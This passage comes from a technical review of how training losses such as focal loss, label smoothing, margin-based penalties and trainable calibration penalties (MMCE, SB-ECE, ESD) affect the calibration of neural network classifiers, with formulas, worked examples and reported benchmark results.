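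Some of the networks trained with focal loss were also better at flagging unfamiliar images. For the 110-layer ResNet, the chance that a random house-number image got a higher entropy than a random CIFAR-10 image was 62% with cross-entropy and 91% with FLSD-53. Temperature scaling didn't help. The benefit isn't unique to focal loss, since training on the Brier score reached 95%. It also varies by network, since the wide ResNet already reached 97% with cross-entropy.

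### When the two errors do not cancel

The amount of underconfidence that focal loss adds depends on γ. The loss doesn't adjust this amount to match the overconfidence it has to offset, which depends on the network and the data.

Focal loss often makes a network underconfident because there is too little overconfidence to offset. A temperature below 1 indicates underconfidence. The Tree-LSTM on SST needed a temperature of 1.8 after training with cross-entropy, but 0.7 after FLSD-53 and 0.5 after focal loss with γ = 3, where ECE was 16.1%. With γ = 2, the temperature was 1.0 and ECE was 3.1%, so a milder focal loss would have worked well.

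Focal loss can also leave a network overconfident. With FLSD-53, the network trained on 20 Newsgroups still required a temperature of 1.5, and the 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.6%.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10 with γ from 0 to 3, ten times each. The γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. When they cut the training data to a tenth, the best γ for the deepest network rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets lead to more overfitting, so the offset explanation predicts that they need a higher γ. These results support it better than the 2020 comparison does. On the larger set of house numbers, focal loss didn't beat cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also did better on most of 30 further datasets, but applying the map c to the focal networks made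 them roughly as good.

Focal loss can also worsen calibration when it is combined with another remedy for overconfidence. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues combined it with label smoothing, a larger γ always made ECE worse. A similar effect may explain why focal loss raised ECE when Morosini and colleagues used the SAM optimiser, which already gave a low ECE with cross-entropy. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) found that focal loss calibrated worse than an uncorrected baseline on a version of CIFAR-100, and that its effect depended heavily on the architecture.

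### AdaFocal and dual focal loss

*AdaFocal* (2022) introduced a method of the same name that adjusts γ during training. It groups validation predictions by confidence, then raises γ for groups where the network is overconfident and lowers it for groups where the network is underconfident. If lowering γ isn't enough, training switches to inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to examples with a high p and so raises confidence. The method needs labelled validation data throughout training, whereas temperature scaling needs it only at the end.

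Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) changed the weight instead. Their dual focal loss is

−(1 − p + r)^γ · log p

where r is the highest probability among the classes ranked below the true class. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.5. With γ = 3, the ordinary focal weight is 0.125 whatever the other probabilities are. The dual weight is 0.97 if a single rival has 0.49, and 0.17 if nine other classes share the remainder equally. Training thus keeps pushing when there is a close rival, which counteracts underconfidence.

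In Tao and colleagues' experiments, which used a single random seed, the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 1.1% without temperature scaling and a test error of 22.7%, both lower than with FLSD-53. On 20 Newsgroups, ECE was 1.8%, but the error was 28.7%, two percentage points higher than with cross-entropy. Some of the improvement in calibration may not depend on the rival class. On CIFAR-10, replacing r with a constant of 0.1 lowered ECE from 1.55% to 1.15%, while the full method lowered it to 0.46%.

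In one comparison, dual focal loss and AdaFocal were evenly matched. Dual focal loss had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) for 50-layer ResNets (1.1% against 1.4% on CIFAR-100), and AdaFocal had the lower ECE for 110-layer ResNets (1.4% against 2.9%). Combining the two gave an ECE of 1.1% for both networks.

Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce such low figures for AdaFocal, although they followed its published settings and wrote to its authors. They trained a 50-layer ResNet five times with each loss and report results after temperature scaling:

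| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 1.03% | 77.6% | 3.01% | 49.9% | 5.57% |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 95.0% | 1.05% | 77.7% | 1.66% | 50.6% | 3.27% |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 94.3% | 1.48% | 77.3% | 1.28% | 51.6% | 2.21% |
| Focal, γ = 7 | 93.1% | 0.66% | 76.3% | 1.83% | 50.9% | 1.01% |
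| FLSD-53 | 94.6% | 1.30% | 77.5% | 1.89% | 52.1% | 2.06% |
| AdaFocal | 94.9% | 1.80% | 77.6% | 2.96% | 51.6% | 2.97% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with focal loss at γ = 7 lowered ECE by 0.4 points and accuracy by 1.9 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, every form of focal loss improved both ECE and accuracy. A mild γ of 1 did not reduce accuracy on any of the three datasets, and it nearly halved ECE on two of them.

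Komisarenko and Kull also used the map c without changing the training loss. They applied it after temperature scaling and fitted γ and the temperature together on validation data. For the network trained with ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, this lowered ECE from 3.0% to 2.1%, and accuracy stayed the same because c doesn't change the predicted class.

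## What do label smoothing, entropy penalties and margin limits do?

Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and margin-based label smoothing all give a loss that is lowest at a finite gap between the logits, whereas focal loss is lowest at full confidence in the labelled class. Once a training example reaches that gap, widening it raises the loss. Calibration then depends on whether the size of the gap suits the network and the data.

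### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a fraction α of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The target becomes 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for every other class. With 10 classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Another version spreads α over the wrong classes only, which gives 0.90 and 0.011.

The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. Training therefore raises the true logit while its probability is below 0.91 and lowers it above that point. The loss is lowest when the true logit exceeds every other logit by

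gap = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

In the example, the gap is log 91, or about 4.5. With 1,000 classes and the same α, the gap is 9.1 and the confidence is 0.90.

Label smoothing does not give a strictly proper loss. With smoothing of 0.1 over ten classes, if a class has a true probability of 0.7, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.64. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) describe this as learning a softened version of the true probabilities in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. Like focal loss, label smoothing can improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence from another source.

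Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured how well this works:

| Task | Network | α | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 56 layers | 0.05 | 15.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| English–German translation | Transformer | 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

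Label smoothing with α = 0.1 raised accuracy from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and left it at 80.9% on ImageNet. It also improved translations, but NLL was worse than with ordinary training at every temperature tested. Mukhoti and colleagues later measured a less favourable calibration error of 7.8% on CIFAR-100 with the same α.

### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted a multiple of the output entropy H from the usual loss:

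loss = cross-entropy − β · H(p)

Setting the slope to zero shows where the two terms balance. If q is the probability of the true class at that point, then

gap = 1 / (β · q)

With 10 classes and β = 0.1, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.9996, so the penalty barely limits confidence. Raising β to 0.25 gives a confidence of 0.90, about the same as label smoothing with α = 0.1. At β = 1, the confidence is only 0.48.

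Pereyra and colleagues wanted better accuracy and did not report calibration error. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, a 40-layer DenseNet had a test error of 7.04% with dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Adding label smoothing lowered it to 6.89%, and adding the confidence penalty instead lowered it to 6.77%. With data augmentation, the penalty didn't help. On the MNIST digits, the best weight for the penalty was β = 1, with an error of 1.17%. A network that fully minimised the loss with this weight would have a confidence of 0.48 on its training digits, so the weight that was best for accuracy could have made the probabilities far too low.

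Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both penalise distance from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. Label smoothing uses KL(u ‖ p), which grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The confidence penalty uses KL(p ‖ u), which never exceeds log K, or 2.3 for 10 classes, so it has a much weaker effect on very confident outputs.

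Pereyra and colleagues also tried penalising only outputs whose entropy was below a threshold. Training converged faster, but they mostly used the penalty without a threshold to avoid tuning another hyperparameter.

### Margin-based label smoothing

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, applied a similar threshold to the logits. For each class, they measured the gap between the highest logit and that class's logit. The average of these gaps is close to the quantity that label smoothing penalises:

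KL(u ‖ p) ≤ average gap ≤ KL(u ‖ p) + log K

Label smoothing adds a penalty roughly proportional to the gaps between logits. The penalty is zero only when all logits are equal, which makes the output useless because every class gets the same probability. Liu and colleagues interpret the confidence penalty and focal loss in the same way, as soft versions of the constraint that every gap be zero. For focal loss, the argument relies on the loose entropy bound.

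Cross-entropy keeps the network from reaching equal logits, but the penalty still works against it at every gap, including those that cause no overconfidence. Margin-based label smoothing (MbLS) therefore leaves gaps up to a limit m unpenalised:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σₖ max(0, z_max − zₖ − m)

Here z_max is the highest logit. On a correctly classified example, cross-entropy widens the gaps between z_max and the other logits until they reach m. Liu and colleagues used a weight of λ = 0.1, which makes the penalty's gradient larger than cross-entropy's beyond that point, so the gaps stop at m. Using validation data, they chose m = 6 for CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.978, and m = 10 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, which corresponds to 0.991.

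A 50-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet had an ECE of 3.7% and an accuracy of 65.0% with cross-entropy, 3.2% and 65.8% with label smoothing, and 1.6% and 64.7% with MbLS. On photographs of 200 bird species, MbLS lowered the ECE of a 101-layer ResNet from 6.8% to 2.8% and raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 74.6%. Label smoothing was just as accurate, but its ECE was 5.2%.

*ACLS* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2023) argues that MbLS leaves room for overconfidence because it softens the targets of every class except the predicted one. The MbLS formula doesn't support this, because its gradient pushes the highest logit down by as much as it pushes all the others up combined. The ACLS loss, whose penalty strengthens the further a logit gap exceeds the limit, had an ECE of 1.05% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 1.64% for MbLS.

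### Class-adaptive weights

MbLS uses the same weight λ for every class, although some classes are harder or have fewer training images. In *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*, Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022) introduced CALS, which gives each class its own weight and adjusts it after every epoch using validation data. A class's weight rises if its logit tends to be more than m below the highest logit, and falls otherwise. The paper compares CALS with the other losses on ImageNet and on ImageNet-LT, a version with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class.

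| Loss | ImageNet, ResNet-50: ECE | Accuracy | ImageNet, Swin: ECE | Accuracy | ImageNet-LT, ResNet-50: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.19% | 75.2% | 9.95% | 75.6% | 28.12% | 37.9% |
| Confidence penalty | 8.27% | 75.2% | 9.88% | 75.8% | 28.14% | 37.7% |
| Label smoothing | 2.57% | 76.0% | 7.32% | 75.4% | 10.46% | 37.9% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 73.9% | 3.19% | 75.6% | 18.37% | 36.0% |
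| MbLS | 4.44% | 75.8% | 1.95% | 77.2% | 6.16% | 38.3% |
| CALS | 1.46% | 76.4% | 1.61% | 77.1% | 2.15% | 38.6% |

The confidence penalty hardly changed ECE, as expected from its high stopping point. On ImageNet, MbLS was worse calibrated than label smoothing with the ResNet but much better with Swin, so a limit that suits one network may not suit another. CALS had the lowest ECE in all three tests without losing accuracy relative to cross-entropy, and its lead was largest on the unbalanced data. The comparison favours CALS somewhat, because it used validation labels throughout training, while the settings for the older losses mostly came from earlier papers.

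The ranking of losses also depends on the measure. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compares a newer loss, NeSCal, with six others, including label smoothing and MbLS. It reports that NeSCal came first or second on NLL in seven of eight image and tabular settings, but did less well on ECE before temperature scaling.

### Logit normalisation

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, removed the size of the logits from the training loss altogether. They divided the logit vector z by its length ‖z‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

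loss = cross-entropy of softmax(z / (τ · ‖z‖))

The rescaled logit vector always has length 1/τ, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction. With 10 classes, the loss is lowest when the true class's rescaled logit exceeds each of the others by about 1.05/τ. At τ = 0.04, the value used for CIFAR-10, this gap is 26, so training still pushes the network toward near-certain predictions on the rescaled logits.

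After training, however, the softmax uses the original logits, whose size the loss never controlled. In a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the logit vectors had an average length of about 1.5. A vector of that length can't give a confidence above about 0.35, yet the network was right on 94.7% of test images. Its ECE was 67.0%, compared with 3.2% for cross-entropy. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.41% and 0.66%, respectively. The two losses gave almost the same accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

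Wei and colleagues designed the loss mainly to detect images from outside the training classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, averaged over six collections. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) argues that the loss draws the network's internal features towards a single point, which can discard useful differences between images.

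Squentropy, a loss from Hui and colleagues, holds the wrong-class logits near zero, but it keeps falling as the correct-class logit grows, without limit. Still, it had the lowest ECE on 26 of 32 tasks in a comparison with cross-entropy and squared loss.

### The same pressure on every example

Label smoothing applies the same pressure to easy and hard examples. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show this with an exact identity:

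label-smoothing loss = cross-entropy + α · (z_true − z_mean)

Here z_true is the logit of the true class and z_mean is the average of all the logits. The added term lowers the true logit with the same strength whether the network is right or wrong, and whether it is overconfident or not.

Too much smoothing causes underconfidence. When Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues raised α from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, ECE rose from 3.2% to 6.5%, 12.1% and 18.0%. Accuracy stayed between 65.0% and 65.8%, so someone tuning α for accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

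On misclassified examples, label smoothing's added term works against correcting the error. If the true class has a probability of 0.1, the push to raise its logit is 0.81 with label smoothing (10 classes, α = 0.1) and 0.90 with cross-entropy. Zhou and colleagues instead penalised the highest logit, whether or not it belonged to the true class. Their method, MaxSup, uses the MbLS penalty with m = 0, averaged over the classes. A 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet reached 76.4% accuracy with cross-entropy, 76.9% with label smoothing and 77.7% with MaxSup. It isn't clear that the different treatment of misclassified examples explains the gain. In a small transformer, removing only the part of label smoothing that works against correcting errors raised accuracy from 75.91% to 75.98%.

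Label smoothing can also make confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong. Xia and colleagues calculated that, among predictions with equal confidence, label smoothing lowers the highest logit more when the prediction is more likely to be right. They tested ImageNet classifiers on a mixture of photographs and sketches and kept the most confident 10% of predictions. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy got 1.8% of these wrong, compared with 5.2% for those trained with label smoothing at α = 0.1. Rescaling the logits after training recovered much of the lost performance.

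### Lost similarity between classes

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same target, so it trains the network to give a photograph of a cat the same probability for "fox" as for "truck". Müller and colleagues plotted the activations of the layer before the logits. With ordinary training, each class formed a broad cluster, and some of its images were closer than others to a given other class. With label smoothing, the training images formed tight clusters about equally far from the other classes, which removed most of this information about similarity.

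Label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student learns which classes resemble each other from the teacher's small probabilities for wrong classes, and label smoothing removes some of this information. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

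That comparison changed two things at once, since the second teacher also had no dropout. A test on CIFAR-10 varied the smoothing, with a 56-layer ResNet as the teacher and AlexNet, an older network, as the student. Smoothing made the teachers more accurate, but their students did no better than an AlexNet trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse. Students of teachers trained without smoothing outperformed both those students and the directly trained AlexNet.

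*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that smoothing helps a teacher separate classes that are hard to tell apart and that this benefit usually outweighs the lost information.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar loss when they kept the features of trained ImageNet networks fixed and fitted a new linear classifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.4% with features from ordinary training, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup. MaxSup, which penalises the highest logit instead of the true class's logit, avoided most of the drop in accuracy in this test.

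## How can calibration error be turned into a training penalty?

Focal loss, label smoothing and margin limits lower confidence by an amount that depends on their settings, not on how overconfident the network is. A calibration penalty compares confidence with accuracy during training, so it can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. ECE is hard to train on, although it is the obvious candidate for the penalty.

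### Why ECE is hard to train on

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Two steps in the calculation of ECE hide this information.

Calibration error compares the model's confidence on example i, pᵢ, with cᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training gets no useful gradient from cᵢ. A slight change in the weights usually leaves the predicted class unchanged, so cᵢ is constant and its slope is zero. When another class overtakes the predicted one, cᵢ may jump between 0 and 1, and its slope is undefined there.

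ECE also sorts confidences into bins. With 15 bins of equal width, one boundary falls at 0.933, so a confidence that rises from 0.91 to 0.93 stays in its bin, but at 0.94 it belongs entirely to the next one. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) argued that this sorting makes ECE untrainable, because the slope of bin membership is zero inside a bin and undefined at its edges.

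Plain ECE can still work as a training penalty. While no prediction crosses a bin edge, the average confidence in each bin changes smoothly, so training can lower every confidence in an overconfident bin. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, added plain ECE to cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, with five runs per setting. With 512 images per batch, test ECE fell from 22.4% to 14.6%, and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 68.2%. Smaller batches helped less. Test ECE was 18.1% with 256 images per batch and 21.0% with 128, hardly better than with no penalty.

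The small-sample bias of expected calibration error (ECE) is a suspected problem when ECE is used as a training penalty. For example, if a bin holds a single prediction, its accuracy is either 0 or 1, so when the prediction is right, the penalty pushes the confidence towards 1, just as cross-entropy does. A useful penalty therefore has to work on the small batches used in training.

### The general objective

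As before, the total loss is the classification loss + λ × the penalty. The classification loss is usually cross-entropy, though some researchers use focal loss. It is a sum over single images, but the penalty needs a batch. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) points out this limitation of image classification: each image provides only one confidence and one right-or-wrong value. For most penalties, a training step goes like this:

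1. The network classifies a batch of perhaps 64 to 512 images.
2. The program records each confidence pᵢ and each correctness value cᵢ.
3. It computes the penalty from these values and adds it to the classification loss.
4. It computes the gradient with every cᵢ held constant and updates the weights.

Because cᵢ is held constant, the penalty directly adjusts only the model's confidence, while the classification loss trains it to correct wrong answers. The penalty can still change some predicted classes as a side effect, since all predictions depend on the same weights.

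The penalties are on different scales, so the same λ can be strong for one and weak for another. To compare them, suppose a large batch has two equal groups, one with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other with a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.75. ECE is 0.10, as long as the groups fall into different bins.

### DCA and MDCA: averages over the batch

The simplest penalty is the difference between confidence and accuracy, or DCA, from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*:

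DCA = |(1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ|

N is the number of images in the batch. DCA is ECE with a single bin. If average confidence is above accuracy, the penalty pushes every confidence in the batch down with equal force, including those that were already too low. In the two-group example, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so DCA is zero and the penalty does nothing.

DCA's only setting is λ. Liang and colleagues mostly used values between 10 and 15, and found that 1 and 5 were usually too small. They tested four networks on four sets of medical images, with two runs each. They kept each network's ImageNet-trained main layers fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Averaged over the 16 combinations, DCA lowered ECE from 10.1% to 3.5% and raised accuracy from 83.1% to 83.5%.

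The average hides some losses in accuracy. With AlexNet on mammograms, ECE fell from 21.6% to 5.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 67.7% to 62.9%. Temperature scaling reached an average ECE of 4.3%, but some of its results look odd. For one network on head scans, it raised ECE from 1.0% to 8.1%, which a well-fitted temperature should rarely do.

MDCA, the multi-class version, is from Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. It compares the average probability of each class with how often that class occurs in the batch:

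MDCA = (1/K) Σₖ |(1/N) Σᵢ pᵢₖ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢₖ|

Here pᵢₖ is the probability of class k for image i, and yᵢₖ is 1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise. The penalty covers all K probabilities, not just the highest one. It also replaces the correctness indicator with the labels, which don't depend on the weights. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues suggest that this is why MDCA lowered ECE further than DCA in their tests. But DCA also has a usable gradient when cᵢ is held constant, so the explanation is not entirely convincing.

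MDCA can miss overconfidence. For example, suppose a batch contains five cats and five dogs, and a network calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, each time with a probability of 0.99. The average probability of each class is 0.5, which matches its share of the labels, so the penalty is zero although every answer is wrong. MDCA penalises predicting some classes too often and others too rarely, and it isn't obvious from the formula why that should make a network less confident overall.

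The only setting to tune is again λ. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tried values from 1 to 25 and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. In a separate test on images of house numbers, larger values eventually worsened both calibration and accuracy. Batches of 64 or 128 images gave the best calibration.

### MMCE: comparing pairs of predictions

The maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE, compares every prediction in the batch with every other. It comes from Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, a paper from 2018. Call cᵢ − pᵢ the residual of prediction i. It is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Then

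MMCE² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) · k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

k(pᵢ, pⱼ) = exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ| / 0.4)

The kernel k is 1 when two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. The number 0.4 is its width.

Suppose a batch holds two predictions, both with a confidence of 0.9, one right and one wrong. The residuals are 0.1 and −0.9, and the kernel is 1 for every pair. The double sum has four terms:

- the right answer paired with itself: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
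- the wrong answer paired with itself: (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.81
- the two mixed pairs: 2 × 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.18

The total is 0.64. Dividing by N² = 4 gives 0.16, and the square root is 0.4, which equals the gap between the average confidence of 0.9 and the accuracy of 0.5. MMCE reaches zero if both confidences fall to 0.5, so it also lowers the confidence of the right answer, which cross-entropy would keep raising.

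MMCE equals DCA when all confidences are equal, and the kernel matters only when they differ. In the two-group example, the average residuals are −0.10 at a confidence of 0.95 and +0.10 at 0.65. The kernel between the groups is 0.47, so the errors only partly cancel and MMCE is 0.051. A kernel width of 0.1 would raise it to 0.069. With this kernel, MMCE never exceeds the true ECE, and with unlimited data it is zero only if the confidences are perfectly calibrated.

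Comparing all pairs in a batch of N examples takes N² steps, but N is small. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues mostly used 128 examples, and training took at most 10% longer. In their tests, ECE changed little with the weight λ, whereas it rose sharply on either side of the best weight for the confidence penalty. ECE is more sensitive to the kernel width, which Yoon and colleagues later found affected it noticeably on images and text.

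In practice, Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues weighted the formula so that the right answers and the wrong answers in each batch had equal total weight, because networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on test data. The weighted version had a lower ECE than the original on six of seven tasks, but a lower accuracy on four of the seven.

The weighting also changes which confidence minimizes the penalty. Suppose a batch is perfectly calibrated, with every prediction at a confidence of 0.9 and 90% of them correct. The original MMCE is zero. The weighted version is 0.8, because it treats the batch as if half the answers were wrong, and it would be lowest at a confidence of 0.5. Weighted MMCE therefore pushes confidence below the calibrated value on the training data. Like focal loss, it may work partly because it offsets the overconfidence that appears on test data.

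### SB-ECE: bins with soft edges

Soft-binned ECE, or SB-ECE, keeps the bins but lets each prediction belong to several of them at once. Karandikar and colleagues defined the membership of a confidence p in bin m as

uₘ(p) = exp(−(p − ξₘ)² / T) / Σₗ exp(−(p − ξₗ)² / T)

where ξₘ is the centre of the bin and T is a temperature, unrelated to the one in temperature scaling. With 15 bins and T = 0.01, a confidence of 0.93 belongs 39% to the top bin, and one of 0.94 belongs 43% to it. With hard bins the share would jump from 0 to 100%.

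The rest follows the ordinary formula. Each bin's size Sₘ is the sum of the memberships, and its accuracy Aₘ and average confidence Cₘ are averages weighted by membership:

SB-ECE = Σₘ (Sₘ / N) · |Aₘ − Cₘ|

For training, Karandikar and colleagues used a variant that compares each prediction's confidence with the accuracy of the bins it belongs to. Correctness is still fixed, but the gradient can now pass through the bin memberships as well as the average confidences.

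The user has to choose the number of bins, T and λ. In the two-group example with 15 bins, SB-ECE is 0.097 at T = 0.01, close to the ECE of 0.10. At T = 0.1, the bins overlap so much that the two groups' errors partly cancel, and SB-ECE drops to 0.040. A very small T brings back the hard bin edges. Yoon and colleagues searched values of T from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found that the choice clearly affected the final ECE.

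SB-ECE can also be used after training. Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature for temperature scaling by minimising SB-ECE instead of NLL, which usually gave a lower ECE, especially on corrupted images.

### AvUC: certain when right, uncertain when wrong

Accuracy versus uncertainty calibration, or AvUC, sorts predictions in two ways: right or wrong, and certain or uncertain. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, call a prediction certain if its entropy is at or below a threshold. The penalty grows with the two undesirable groups:

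AvUC = log(1 + (right but uncertain + wrong but certain) / (right and certain + wrong and uncertain))

Counts have no gradient, so each prediction instead contributes a number between 0 and 1. A wrong but certain prediction, for example, adds (1 − p)(1 − tanh u), where p is its confidence and u is its entropy. To set the entropy threshold, Krishnan and Tickoo first train for a few epochs without the penalty, then take the point halfway between the mean entropy of the right predictions and that of the wrong ones.

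AvUC rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to refinement than to calibration, so it does not measure calibration error. Suppose ten predictions all have a confidence of 0.8, eight are right, and all ten count as certain. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but with plain counts the penalty is log(1 + 2/8) = 0.22. It reaches zero only if every right answer is certain and every wrong one is uncertain.

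Krishnan and Tickoo designed AvUC mainly for Bayesian networks, which learn a range of values for each weight. They also added it to the cross-entropy loss for an ordinary 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. ECE fell from 4.6% to 3.4% on normal test images and from 31.5% to 23.2% on the most heavily corrupted ones. Compared with training on AvUC, using it only to choose a temperature after training gave a lower ECE on the normal images (2.1%) but a higher one on the corrupted images (27.7%).

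Karandikar and colleagues found that AvUC gave poor calibration in ordinary networks, and they traced this to its formula. A wrong but certain prediction contributes (1 − p)(1 − tanh u), which shrinks as p rises, so the network can lower the penalty by becoming even more confident in a mistake. Calibration improved when they blocked the gradient through p. Their own version, soft AvUC, leaves p out and replaces the sharp entropy threshold with a gradual one, which adds a second setting for how gradual the threshold is.

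### ESD: running totals instead of bins

The expected squared difference, or ESD, needs neither bins nor a kernel. Yoon and colleagues start from a simple property of calibrated predictions. If one sorts them by confidence and adds up their residuals from the lowest confidence upwards, the expected total stays at zero all the way. For each prediction i, let gᵢ be the running total up to its confidence, divided by the number of other predictions:

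gᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ [pⱼ ≤ pᵢ] · (cⱼ − pⱼ)

The square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. ESD is the average of gᵢ², with a correction for chance:

ESD = (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢ² − sᵢ² / (N − 1))

Here sᵢ² is the variance of the terms that make up gᵢ. The correction is necessary because squaring, like the absolute values in ECE, makes chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Yoon and colleagues proved that the correction makes the expected value of ESD equal to the true squared difference for any batch size.

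In the two-group example, the running total at a confidence of 0.65 is half the batch times 0.10, or 0.05. At 0.95, the other group's error brings the total back to zero. The average of the squared totals is (0.0025 + 0) / 2 = 0.00125. The errors cancel only once both groups are included, so ESD penalizes the miscalibration that DCA misses.

The bracket [pⱼ ≤ pᵢ] has no useful gradient, just like a hard bin, and training treats it as a constant. This doesn't seem to matter much. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ESD gave an ECE between 2.9% and 3.9% with batches of 64 to 512 images, compared with 5.5% for cross-entropy alone. Tuning ESD also takes less compute than tuning MMCE or SB-ECE, because λ is its only setting.

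### Penalties on the whole probability vector

Most of these penalties look only at the predicted class. Two others aim at full calibration.

Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, turned the kernel estimate R of the true class frequencies into a penalty computed on each batch. Write fⱼ for the probability vector of image j and yⱼ for its label, a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Then

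Rⱼ = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(fⱼ, fᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(fⱼ, fᵢ)

penalty = (1/N) Σⱼ ‖Rⱼ − fⱼ‖ᵖ

The exponent p is usually 1 or 2. The kernel k is a Dirichlet density, a standard distribution over probability vectors, and its bandwidth h determines how similar two predictions must be to count as neighbours. The labels are constants and everything else is smooth, so the estimate needs no workaround for a correctness indicator. The computation grows with the square of the batch size. The estimate converges to the true error as the amount of data grows without limit and the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, provided the predictions are spread smoothly enough.

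The estimate can be inaccurate in small batches. The two predictions from the MMCE example show this, with two classes, p = 1 and only the probability of the predicted class considered. Each prediction has the other as its only neighbour, so the estimated frequency of correct answers is 0 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. The gaps are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, and their average is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

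A bandwidth that is too narrow has the same effect in a larger batch. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, show that choosing the bandwidth by maximum likelihood, the usual method, tends to make it too narrow. The estimate then mostly copies the nearest neighbour's label, so chance variation is counted as calibration error. The same variation lowers the estimated refinement by an equal amount, so it cancels when the two estimates are added. Zhou et al. therefore choose the bandwidth for which this sum best matches the loss observed on each prediction. This improved the estimator as a measure of calibration error.

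Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues had earlier tried a similar penalty for confidence alone, which estimated accuracy from neighbouring predictions. A 50-layer ResNet trained with it on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 4.9%, worse than the 4.3% with plain cross-entropy. They suspected that the kernel values in the denominator made the gradient hard to use.

Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko also show what such a penalty does to the balance between calibration and refinement. With two classes and squared error as the classification loss,

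squared error + λ × calibration error = (1 + λ) × calibration error + refinement

where calibration error means the squared version. At λ = 1, an improvement in refinement counts only half as much as an equal improvement in calibration.

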